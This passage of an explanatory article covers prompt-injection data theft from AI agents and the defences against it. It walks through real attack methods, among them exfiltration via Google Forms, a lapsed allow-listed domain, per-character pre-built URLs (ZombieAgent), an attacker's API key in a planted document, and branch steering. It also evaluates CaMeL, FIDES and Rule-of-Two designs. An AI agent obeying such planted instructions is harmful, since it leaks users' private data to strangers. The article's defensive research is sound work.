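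Defences with similar security could differ in how often the model discarded the planted text instead of treating it as content. Where the undefended Llama 3.1 8B had obeyed the planted question, SecAlign led the model to treat it as content in 54.0% of cases and discard it in 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, the figures were 26.8% and 60.3%. Some of this loss is avoidable, because training a SecAlign model to prefer using the text over discarding it cut the share discarded from 53.5% to 16.8% on an editing task the model had not practised, while obedience stayed below 1%.

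Hermon and colleagues also derive when it makes sense to remove a suspicious passage. If α is the probability that it is malicious, C_sec the cost of a successful attack and C_fid the cost of losing harmless text, removal is better when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

When one in 10,000 results is an attack, a result the detector flags has a 0.94% chance of being malicious. By their rule, dropping it is worthwhile only if a successful attack would do more than about 105 times as much harm as losing a harmless result. That assumes the model always obeys the injection. If it obeys one in 100, the attack would have to do about 10,500 times as much harm. The harm may be that great for a mailbox full of bank details, but not for a chatbot that summarises recipes. As models become more resistant, automatic deletion gets harder to justify, and a quick second check becomes the better response to an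 alarm.

### What detection is still good for

Detectors can be worth using even if they are easy to beat. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but still call detectors a useful component because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. An attacker who has to get past one must spend time rewriting the attack, and failed attempts on a live target can set off alarms. Detectors that anyone can download, such as PIGuard, hinder attackers least, since an attacker can practise against a private copy. A probe inside a company's own model is harder to practise against, though the company's customers can still observe how the product reacts.

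Detection also leaves records. An agent that leaks data may still give its user an ordinary reply, as it did in the tests by Lan and colleagues, so an alert on the finished session may be the only sign of the leak. If the alert identifies the email responsible, an administrator can search other mailboxes for the same text and change any exposed passwords, which is useful even if the alert comes a day late.

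The strongest practical case is for using detectors in sequence. Suppose a first filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate reads all 10,000 results and passes on about 101. A slower check with the same error rates then reads only those. If the two make independent mistakes, the pair still catches 90% of attacks and raises about one false alarm for each attack caught, instead of about 100. A better first filter also leaves less for the slower check to read. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, if each slower check took one second, their ordinary probes would have required 88 hours of checking per million tool results at the standard threshold, and their retrained probes 21.

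The assumption that mistakes are independent is doubtful, because an attack that reads like normal business may get past the filter, the second check and the model itself for the same reason. Gupta and Tembey's results suggest this, since PIShield was weakest on the attacks that worked. Kale and Vishwanath's results in new applications are more encouraging, since on four of six models the agent ignored most of the attacks that their probes missed. Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.8 are mixed, since its detectors helped much more in coding than in computer use.

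Two detectors are less likely to share a weakness if they read different inputs. An attacker can reword an email until it looks harmless to a classifier, but to steal anything, the attacker must still get the assistant to send data somewhere. If a monitor reads the user's request and the assistant's actions but not the email, the attacker controls less of what it reads. None of these studies tested such a monitor against an attacker who tried to make the theft look like part of the task.

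## Can limits on outgoing requests stop a leak?

When Dana's assistant writes a tool call to open a web address, ordinary program code can compare the address with a list of allowed ones before any request leaves. The code never reads the stranger's email, so it does not have to judge whether the email is honest. Clever wording may persuade the model to ask for the attacker's server, but it has no effect on the check. This is why an allow-list cut leaks to zero in Rahman and Kim's tests while SecAlign did not. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* similarly argues that outgoing requests are comparatively easy to list, whereas an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways.

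The protection depends instead on what happens to data at the permitted addresses, and on whether the check covers every route to an outsider.

### Three rules for opening an address

| Rule | What the program checks | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved domains only | Whether the site is on a list | An approved site that stores or forwards data for outsiders |
| No addresses the model composed | Whether the exact address already appeared in the context | A set of ready-made addresses in text the model reads |
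| Addresses an independent crawler has seen | Whether the exact address is in an index built without user data | A set of ready-made addresses that the crawler has already recorded |

The simplest rule is to approve whole domains. Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool* describes a page-opening tool that developers can restrict to a list of permitted domains. The model can still write anything after the domain name, so one request to an approved site may carry several sentences of private text. This is harmless only if no outsider can read what the site receives. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that many legitimate sites also redirect visitors elsewhere. Checking only the first domain can therefore let through a link that ends at the attacker's server.

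With or without a domain list, Anthropic's tool opens only exact addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in the user's messages or in search results. If an email told Dana's assistant to add her price ceiling to the end of an address, the tool would return an error because the new address had not appeared in the conversation.

But the context includes text from strangers. Willison noted in September 2025, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, that the tool also accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools. If one of those tools searches a mailbox, the fetch restriction permits links in a stranger's email. The attacker cannot get the model to alter a link but can supply as many links as fit in the email. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and advises developers not to use the tool where Claude handles sensitive data alongside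 untrusted text.

In January 2026, OpenAI described a rule under which ChatGPT automatically opens a web address only if that exact address was already public independently of the conversation. ChatGPT checks the address against an index built by a crawler, a program that finds and records web pages, which has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If the address isn't in the index, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. An address that the crawler recorded last month is very unlikely to contain something Dana wrote this morning, whoever owns the site.

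### Approved sites that take data from anyone

Superhuman's list of approved image domains included the host of Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read the answers, so an attacker could use a form to collect stolen data. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a single reply could leak the full text of several emails, or parts of more than 40. The list covered only images, and Superhuman's web search feature could open any address, which gave an attacker a second route.

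Superhuman received the first report on 5 December 2025, switched off the vulnerable features three days later and deployed its last patches on 11 January 2026. The same Google Forms route then turned up in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* dates the report of the Codex flaw to 21 April 2026, and OpenAI has fixed it.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, runs code on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that blocks connections to almost every domain. One exception was Anthropic's own programming interface, which includes a file storage service. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a planted document containing the attacker's access key for that service. The agent used the key to upload the victim's file to the attacker's account without asking for approval. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on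 Claude Haiku two days after Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, and a variant worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the Embrace The Red blog, had already described this route in *Claude Pirate* in October 2025, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the problem then but did not fix it. After the Cowork demonstration, Anthropic began updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a post on rentierdigital's personal blog, calls the February update a partial patch. Checking the domain cannot solve this problem, because requests to the user's account and the attacker's go to the same address. The program would have to check whose key the request carries.

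Google's coding tool Antigravity had a more obvious gap in November 2025, when its default list of approved domains included a public service where anyone can set up a page and record the requests it receives. Google listed data theft through the tool's browser agent as a known issue and said it was working on a fix. EchoLeak also sent data out through an approved service, one run by Microsoft that fetched other addresses on request.

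### A domain that changed hands

An allowlist entry that is safe when a company adds it can become dangerous later. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security exploited a flaw they called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, the AI agent in Salesforce's customer-record software. They submitted an enquiry containing instructions through a public web form that companies use for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions and put customers' email addresses into an image URL.

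Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but the registration of one had lapsed. Anyone could buy that domain for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The researchers registered it, and the customer data arrived in their server's log.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the lapsed domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that the patches stop Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses. Enforcing the list matters more than recovering the domain, because recovering one domain doesn't protect against the next one that lapses.

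### Routes the rule did not cover

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork asks for approval before it sends an email or a Teams message, except when the recipient is the user. This exception could allow a leak even though the user is entitled to read the message, because images in it could carry file download links to an outside server.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) reports that the attack worked in all five trials. The planted text took up five lines of an 81-line instruction file that the user had uploaded. The attack also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, then a recent model. PromptArmor attributed the attack to the product's design and did not report a fix. It advises administrators to block file downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, so that the agent cannot obtain the download links. Users could then read those files only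 in a browser, and could not print them or open them in Word or Excel. Blocking outside images in messages written by the agent would probably disrupt users less, but Microsoft would have to make that change.

Messaging apps create the same gap when they fetch a preview of every link. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent that people often run through chat apps, was exposed by default on Telegram.

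Other gaps appear when a rule covers only part of a product. Claude Cowork's web search and web fetch tools are outside its network controls, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI began checking image addresses in ChatGPT in December 2023, but the Mac and iPhone apps at first lacked the check. Rehberger expects this to remain a risk because not every developer at a large company will know that a safeguard exists.

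### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

A rule limiting requests to exact addresses would have stopped the Superhuman and Salesforce attacks, because both required the model to add stolen text to an address. OpenAI developed such a rule in stages.

When Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak in June 2025, ChatGPT already restricted the images in its replies, but the researchers saw no comparable limit on the pages that the Deep Research agent could open. In response, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open links only if it left them unchanged, a rule close to Anthropic's.

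On 26 September 2025, Radware reported ZombieAgent, an attack that followed the new rule by spelling out the data with 37 ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The researchers also prepared addresses for characters at particular positions, such as an "a" in third place, to keep the characters in order. Three days later they sent OpenAI an improved version that succeeded every time.

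Since the fix in December, ChatGPT has opened links from emails only if they appear in a well-known public index or the user supplied them in the chat, according to aggregoctt's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a reposted news report. The attacker can no longer simply write the set of addresses into the email.

Anthropic's rule failed in the same way in the Claude chat app in July 2026. The app accepted links only from the user, its search tool, or pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul exploited the last of these with a site of nested links. He made it look like a coffee shop's site and included text claiming that an AI assistant had to find its user's profile letter by letter to prove its identity. Each page's address contained the letters so far, so Paul did not need to number the positions. Willison (2026) reports that the site showed this text only to visitors that identified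 themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would have seen nothing odd.

dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, points out that Claude's tool could only read pages and never submit anything, yet every page it opened carried information out. Anthropic's fix was to stop the tool from following links inside pages it has fetched. An August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* still listed such links as permitted for developers who build on Claude, so the fix may apply only to Anthropic's own app.

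### How much can a choice of addresses carry?

OpenAI's index makes the ZombieAgent attack harder but still leaves a way to leak data. Rehberger notes that the owner of a large website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and could build up a vocabulary of thousands. The remaining question is how much data leaves with each request.

If the software permits N addresses, the attacker learns from each request only which one the model chose. That choice conveys at most log₂ N bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. With ZombieAgent's 37 addresses, each request conveys exactly one character (log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits), so a 16-character string takes 16 requests. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses up to 250 characters long. If the model could compose them, a request with a 50-character domain could carry 200 characters.

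If each request can take N forms, K requests have Nᴷ possible sequences and convey at most K × log₂ N bits. Leaking a b-bit secret therefore takes at least b / log₂ N requests, rounded up.

| Permitted addresses | Bits per request | Fewest requests for a six-digit login code | Fewest requests for a 16-character string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 84 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1,369 (every pair of characters) | 10.4 | 2 | 8 |
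| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 5 |

These are the best results an attacker could get. A real model would have to convert the secret into the right addresses without mistakes, and the small model that Lan and colleagues tested already became less reliable when it had to send four pieces.

A cap on requests is useful because halving the number of requests squares the number of addresses an attacker needs to leak the same secret. Suppose a developer allows five requests. With 37 addresses, an attacker can leak at most 26 bits, or five characters. Leaking a 16-character password under the same cap would take 37^(16/5), or about 104,000, addresses. At 15 tokens each, they would fill about 1.6 million tokens, more than the million that many of Anthropic's models can hold. A low cap therefore protects long secrets well when the addresses must already be in the context.

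OpenAI's rule does not have this limit, because the index is outside the context. If a site has a million numbered pages and the crawler has recorded them all, the model can request any of those page numbers and the address will still match the index. The model could then leak a six-digit login code in one request. This follows from the rule as OpenAI describes it, though the company may have other checks that would stop the leak.

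Any cap on outgoing requests above zero still lets a short secret leak. If Harlow wants Dana's ceiling of £41 a unit, stealing the two digits takes two requests, or one if Harlow prepares 100 addresses, one for each two-digit number. Stealing a 1,500-character email one character at a time would take 1,500 requests, so a cap does far more to prevent bulk theft than to protect a single valuable fact.

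The period a cap covers matters as much as the number. Anthropic's tool can limit fetches within one request to the model, but only if the developer sets a limit. Failed fetches count towards it, as they should, because the attacker's server logs those too. But if Dana asks 20 questions a day and each allows five fetches, an attack that restarts with every question could take 100 characters a day. Radware achieved that kind of restart in ChatGPT with instructions in a shared file, which led ChatGPT to store rules in its memory. Each new message then set off the theft again. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking the use of memory in a chat that had already used connected services such as Gmail, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and the connected services afterwards.

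Rehberger also suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a repeat visit sends no new request, and refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either limit would stop an attacker from reusing one address for every "e" in a name. ZombieAgent's numbered addresses would get around both, but the attacker would have to prepare 592 addresses (37 for each of 16 positions) and, under OpenAI's rule, get all of them into the index.

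### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. The model can still choose which stored page to read, but the attacker's server receives no request that would reveal the choice.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The mode also switches off or limits images in replies, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. OpenAI intends it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it.

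Administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available in Lockdown Mode. Each exception needs its own check. For example, allowing an app to create calendar events could reopen the route that Miggo used against Gemini, which involves no web request. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in CyberSensus' *OpenAI Closes the Exits*, the mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but does not guarantee against it.

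### Blocked pages and ignored warnings

All three rules block some pages that users need. A domain list suits an agent with a few known sources, but *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* argues that it is impractical for agents that search widely. A ban on composed addresses stops an assistant from filling in a timetable search, even when the user asked for it. OpenAI's index leaves out new and private pages. Some sites also ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*.

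Suppose Dana asks where an order is, and the address of the supplier's tracking page contains the order number. No crawler has seen that address, so she gets a warning that the link may include information from her conversation. The warning is correct, but the link is safe and she should click it. If one unverified link in 10,000 is malicious, she will learn from the other 9,999 warnings that clicking is safe. OpenAI similarly argues that strict domain lists produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through without thinking. It does not report how often its own check stops a legitimate page or how often users override it.

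Even a careful user may not be able to judge the warning. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* notes that agents' interfaces often shorten addresses, which can hide the stolen data. Showing the full address may not help either, since legitimate sites also put encoded strings in theirs. It is better to leave the user out of the decision where possible, as OpenAI does when its software tells the agent to look for another source. An agent that runs overnight has no user to ask, so its software should refuse any address that fails the check.

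Limits on outgoing requests restrict an assistant least when its job is narrow. Dana's assistant might need only a dozen suppliers' websites, so her firm could allow only those, check that none hosts public forms and watch for lapsed domain registrations. This would keep her mail from a stranger's server, but Harlow could still get her price ceiling because it is a supplier and its website would be on the list.

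## Can private data be kept apart from text an outsider wrote?

An allow-list treats all requests to Harlow's website alike, whether they carry an order number or Dana's price ceiling. Software could do better if it tracked which data is private and which text came from outside. Without such tracking, a designer can still prevent theft by removing one of Willison's three conditions for it: private data, untrusted content or an outbound channel.

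### What an assistant loses

| What Dana gives up | What the assistant can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | Search, summarise and answer mail from approved senders | Read a first enquiry from a new supplier |
| Private data | Research suppliers on the web and fill in their enquiry forms | Tell Dana who is waiting for a reply |
| The outbound channel | Read the whole mailbox and draft replies | Send a reply itself or look something up on a supplier's website |

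None of these is quite the assistant Dana wanted. Letting the assistant read email only from approved senders also leaves a gap, because a supplier can forward a stranger's text or have its email account hacked.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this choice a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. "Changing state" covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, which Willison's conditions leave out because they concern only theft. If a task needs all three in one session, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or some equally reliable check.

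An agent may change its pair of properties partway through a session if the change closes the route to a theft. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web without private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a related result with Isabelle, a proof-checking program. If software withdraws every tool an injection could misuse as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, and never restores those tools, planted text can cause only leaks that the reference agent used for comparison could also produce. The proof does not cover a model that uses a secret to decide when to obey the planted text.

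Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", since an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without that property can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection but makes the rule stricter than it first appears, because an agent that reads untrusted text may not change anything its user cares about without supervision.

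The rule also counts properties per session, but planted text can persist in an assistant's memory, so later sessions have to treat saved notes as untrusted too. Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background agents, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

### Letting the server decide

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. When Dana asks which suppliers are waiting for a reply, the mail server could give the assistant a temporary key. The key would let the assistant read messages that known suppliers sent in the past month, but not send any, and would expire when the assistant answers. If a planted instruction then made the assistant search for bank statements, the server would return nothing. OpenAI likewise advises companies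 to ensure that authorisation controls keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

The key's limits have to come from Dana's request, before the model opens any mail. If the assistant could request wider access after reading a stranger's email, the stranger could use the email to make it do so. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a separate model derives the limits from the user's prompt and others in which people write them. In Costello's attack on ServiceNow, a server that opened only the ticket under review would not have returned the restricted one.

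Least privilege cannot protect data that the assistant needs for its task. If Dana wants help comparing suppliers' prices, the assistant must be able to read them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible message. A server that checks only whether the assistant may send email will let that message through.

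### One email task, two models

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an assistant into a model that plans and a model that reads. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, put the idea into practice, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send the December order list to the address in Harlow's latest email. The planner sees only her request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program:

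```
email   = find_latest_email(sender_name="Harlow")
address = reader("Find the address for orders", email)
orders  = read_file("December orders")
send_email(to=address, body=orders)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it under the name `email` without showing it to the planner. It then passes the email to the reader, a second model with no tools, and stores the address the reader returns. It then opens the order list and sends it to that address.

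Now suppose the email came from a stranger using Harlow's name and contains an instruction to find Dana's bank details and forward them. Even if the reader tries to follow the instruction, it can only return a value for `address`. The program has no step that looks for bank details, and nothing the reader returns can add one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent follows a plan determined only by trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions. A similar split kept one of the agents in Rahman and Kim's tests from leaking anything.

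The stranger can still steal the order list. If the email gives the stranger's own address, the reader will return it, and the last line will send the list there. The plan is exactly what Dana asked for, but the stranger supplied one of the values in it.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control deals with this problem by attaching a label to each value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it, and ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. Computer scientists have studied such labels since the 1970s. CaMeL uses them, and so does FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. In Dana's task, the labels might look like this:

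| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| December order list | Trusted | Dana, Sam in the warehouse, Harlow |
| Email from the false Harlow | Untrusted | Dana, the stranger |
| Address taken from that email | Untrusted | Dana, the stranger |
| A summary of the email and the order list together | Untrusted | Dana |

A value made from several others takes the strictest of their labels for both trust and readership, as summaries do in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. It is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and its only permitted readers are the people allowed to read every source. Encoding or rewording a value does not change its label.

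FIDES can apply two tests to a tool call that sends data. The trust test passes if no untrusted text influenced the choice of tool or the arguments that matter, such as the recipient. The reader test passes if every recipient is permitted to read the data. The stranger's address fails the trust test because it came from an untrusted email, and it fails the reader test because the stranger is not permitted to read the order list, so FIDES blocks the message.

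If the email really came from Harlow, the address would still fail the trust test but pass the reader test, so a system that required both would block Dana's honest request. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let a tool send data if either test passes. Under their rule, Dana can also send the list to somebody new by typing the address herself, since no outsider influenced that decision. The reader test also closes the gap left by the allow-list, because Harlow is not a permitted reader of Dana's price ceiling and a planted instruction therefore could not send it to Harlow's website.

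CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before any data arrives from the mailbox, while FIDES' planner chooses one step at a time. In FIDES, the software replaces untrusted results with names such as `email`. The planner can request the result behind a name, but from then on its whole context counts as untrusted, and the trust test blocks any action that has consequences.

Costa and colleagues prove that the label checks guarantee explicit secrecy, which means that restricted data never flows directly to a place where an unauthorised person can read it. The guarantee holds whatever the model does, provided that the labels and policies are right. It does not ensure that the answers are correct, since a planted sentence could still make the reader return an empty summary.

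### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. A plain agent running GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four areas, but 152 attacks succeeded against it. With label checks added, no attack broke the policies, but the agent's completion rate fell to 42%. FIDES completed 50% with the same checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the plain agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

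Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons exaggerate how much labels reduce performance. The plain agent scored 84% when allowed to act without asking anyone, but many real products ask the user to approve every action with consequences. An agent with labels has to ask only when a check fails. The researchers therefore measured how many tasks each design completed without approval, and how many approvals it needed in the tasks it completed. Their design, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the planner the labels and rules and making it justify opening untrusted text. The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

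| Design | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Plain agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, labels let an agent do more on its own, but even the best design needed help with or failed at four tasks in ten. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), tracking labels also slows an agent enough to be impractical where speed matters.

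CaMeL reduces task completion less for newer models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They switched off CaMeL's data policies, so these figures reflect only the effect of the planner and reader.

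The strongest models also benefit less from a split design. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, CaMeL cut the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. Without CaMeL, the rate was only 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero in 949 attempts for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark used fixed attacks and that GPT-5.5 might be vulnerable to adaptive ones. The reason to use a split design with such a model would therefore be to stop attacks that the benchmark does not include.

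The few attacks that still succeeded exploited the way agents pass data to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the request as its user's own words and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' fix, passes such data through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot read. It stopped every attack in the benchmark and lowered the two strongest models' scores on the maintenance tasks by less than another percentage point.

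### Tasks whose steps depend on a document

If Dana tells the assistant to do whatever the finance director's email asks, no planner can write the steps without reading the email. Costa and colleagues found that such tasks made up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which a defence against prompt injection should prevent when a stranger may have written the file.

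A planner can handle some of these tasks by asking a narrow question. Suppose a meeting should be added to the calendar only if an email requests one. FIDES' planner can have the reader answer yes or no, look at that answer, and if it is yes, tell the reader to extract the date and time. An outsider can make the answer false but cannot use it to deliver instructions. Costa and colleagues describe this method but did not test it.

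CaMeL's planner can instead write a program with branches for each case it expects. Computer use requires many branches because the planner has to anticipate screens it cannot see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that plans for such tasks averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

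An outsider may be able to influence the choice an agent makes at any branch in its plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent's plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and ended up on the attacker's site without leaving its plan.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured the problem with a benchmark of 101 tasks. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a plain split design, so the split alone barely helped. Their defence, COBRA, fixes limits for each branch before the agent reads anything, such as which sites it may contact and which values a form field may take. Software then checks every outgoing request against these limits. No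 attack succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of the split design's performance on harmless tasks. Because the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the harmful action violates the limits in force, this result is better evidence that COBRA enforces its limits than that its planner always chooses the right ones.

### Leaks through the choice of action

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to request a quote from Harlow if stock falls below 200 boxes. The message might contain nothing private, so it passes the reader test. But when it arrives, Harlow learns that stock is below 200. Explicit secrecy permits this leak because the stock figure affects only whether the assistant sends the message.

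Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, non-interference, that would rule out such leaks. They judged it too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything private could then make almost no calls with effects visible to outsiders. A split design still limits the damage, because planted text cannot add branches to the plan. CaMeL has another such leak, because it tries again when a plan fails. If a private value determines whether a check fails, an observer who sees the repeated attempts can learn something about that value.

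### Wrong labels

All these guarantees assume correct labels, and labelling was easier in the experiments than it would be in a company. Costa and colleagues marked a field in AgentDojo as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but nobody has such a list of attacks for a real mailbox. They inferred the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients. That is reasonable for email, but the same method can't determine who should see a spreadsheet in a folder that the whole firm can open. The assistant will refuse a legitimate request if the label on Dana's order list leaves out Harlow, and the check will let her price ceiling through if it is in a file that suppliers may read.

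Software can also lose track of a label. Suppose a program sets `delayed` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a delay. If the email doesn't, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the email determined the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies and that multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes part of the difficulty to the language the plans are written in, a restricted form of Python with features that make it hard to analyse how data moves.

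FIDES and PRUDENTIA also treat tool descriptions as trusted. The description of a malicious tool like those Jia and colleagues generated would therefore reach the planner as part of its trusted instructions.

### Approval by habit

When a check blocks an action, most of these systems ask the user for approval. Users may come to approve these requests as automatically as they click through warnings about links. Security researchers call this confirmation fatigue, and Meta warns that it can defeat the Rule of Two.

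One response is to ask the user for approval less often. If an email lists ten jobs, PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals to FIDES's 36.8, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Nikolaou and colleagues address a related problem: an agent can work through a long task and fail at the end because it never obtained a required approval. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs and reports what is missing so that the planner can add the step.

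Kolluri and colleagues' experiments involved no users. The counts assume that a person would approve every harmless action and reject every malicious one, so they show how often the system would interrupt Dana but not how well she would judge the requests. Endorsement also makes a single wrong decision more harmful, because the text of an endorsed email passes the trust test. PRUDENTIA lets a tool send data if either test passes, so a malicious email that Dana endorsed by habit could direct private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

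The content of the request also matters. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users the labels and the origin of the data. If Dana were told that the December order list was about to go to an address from an unverified email, she would have something concrete to check. Asking whether she trusts the email would require her to spot a lie, a task OpenAI considers too hard for a filter.
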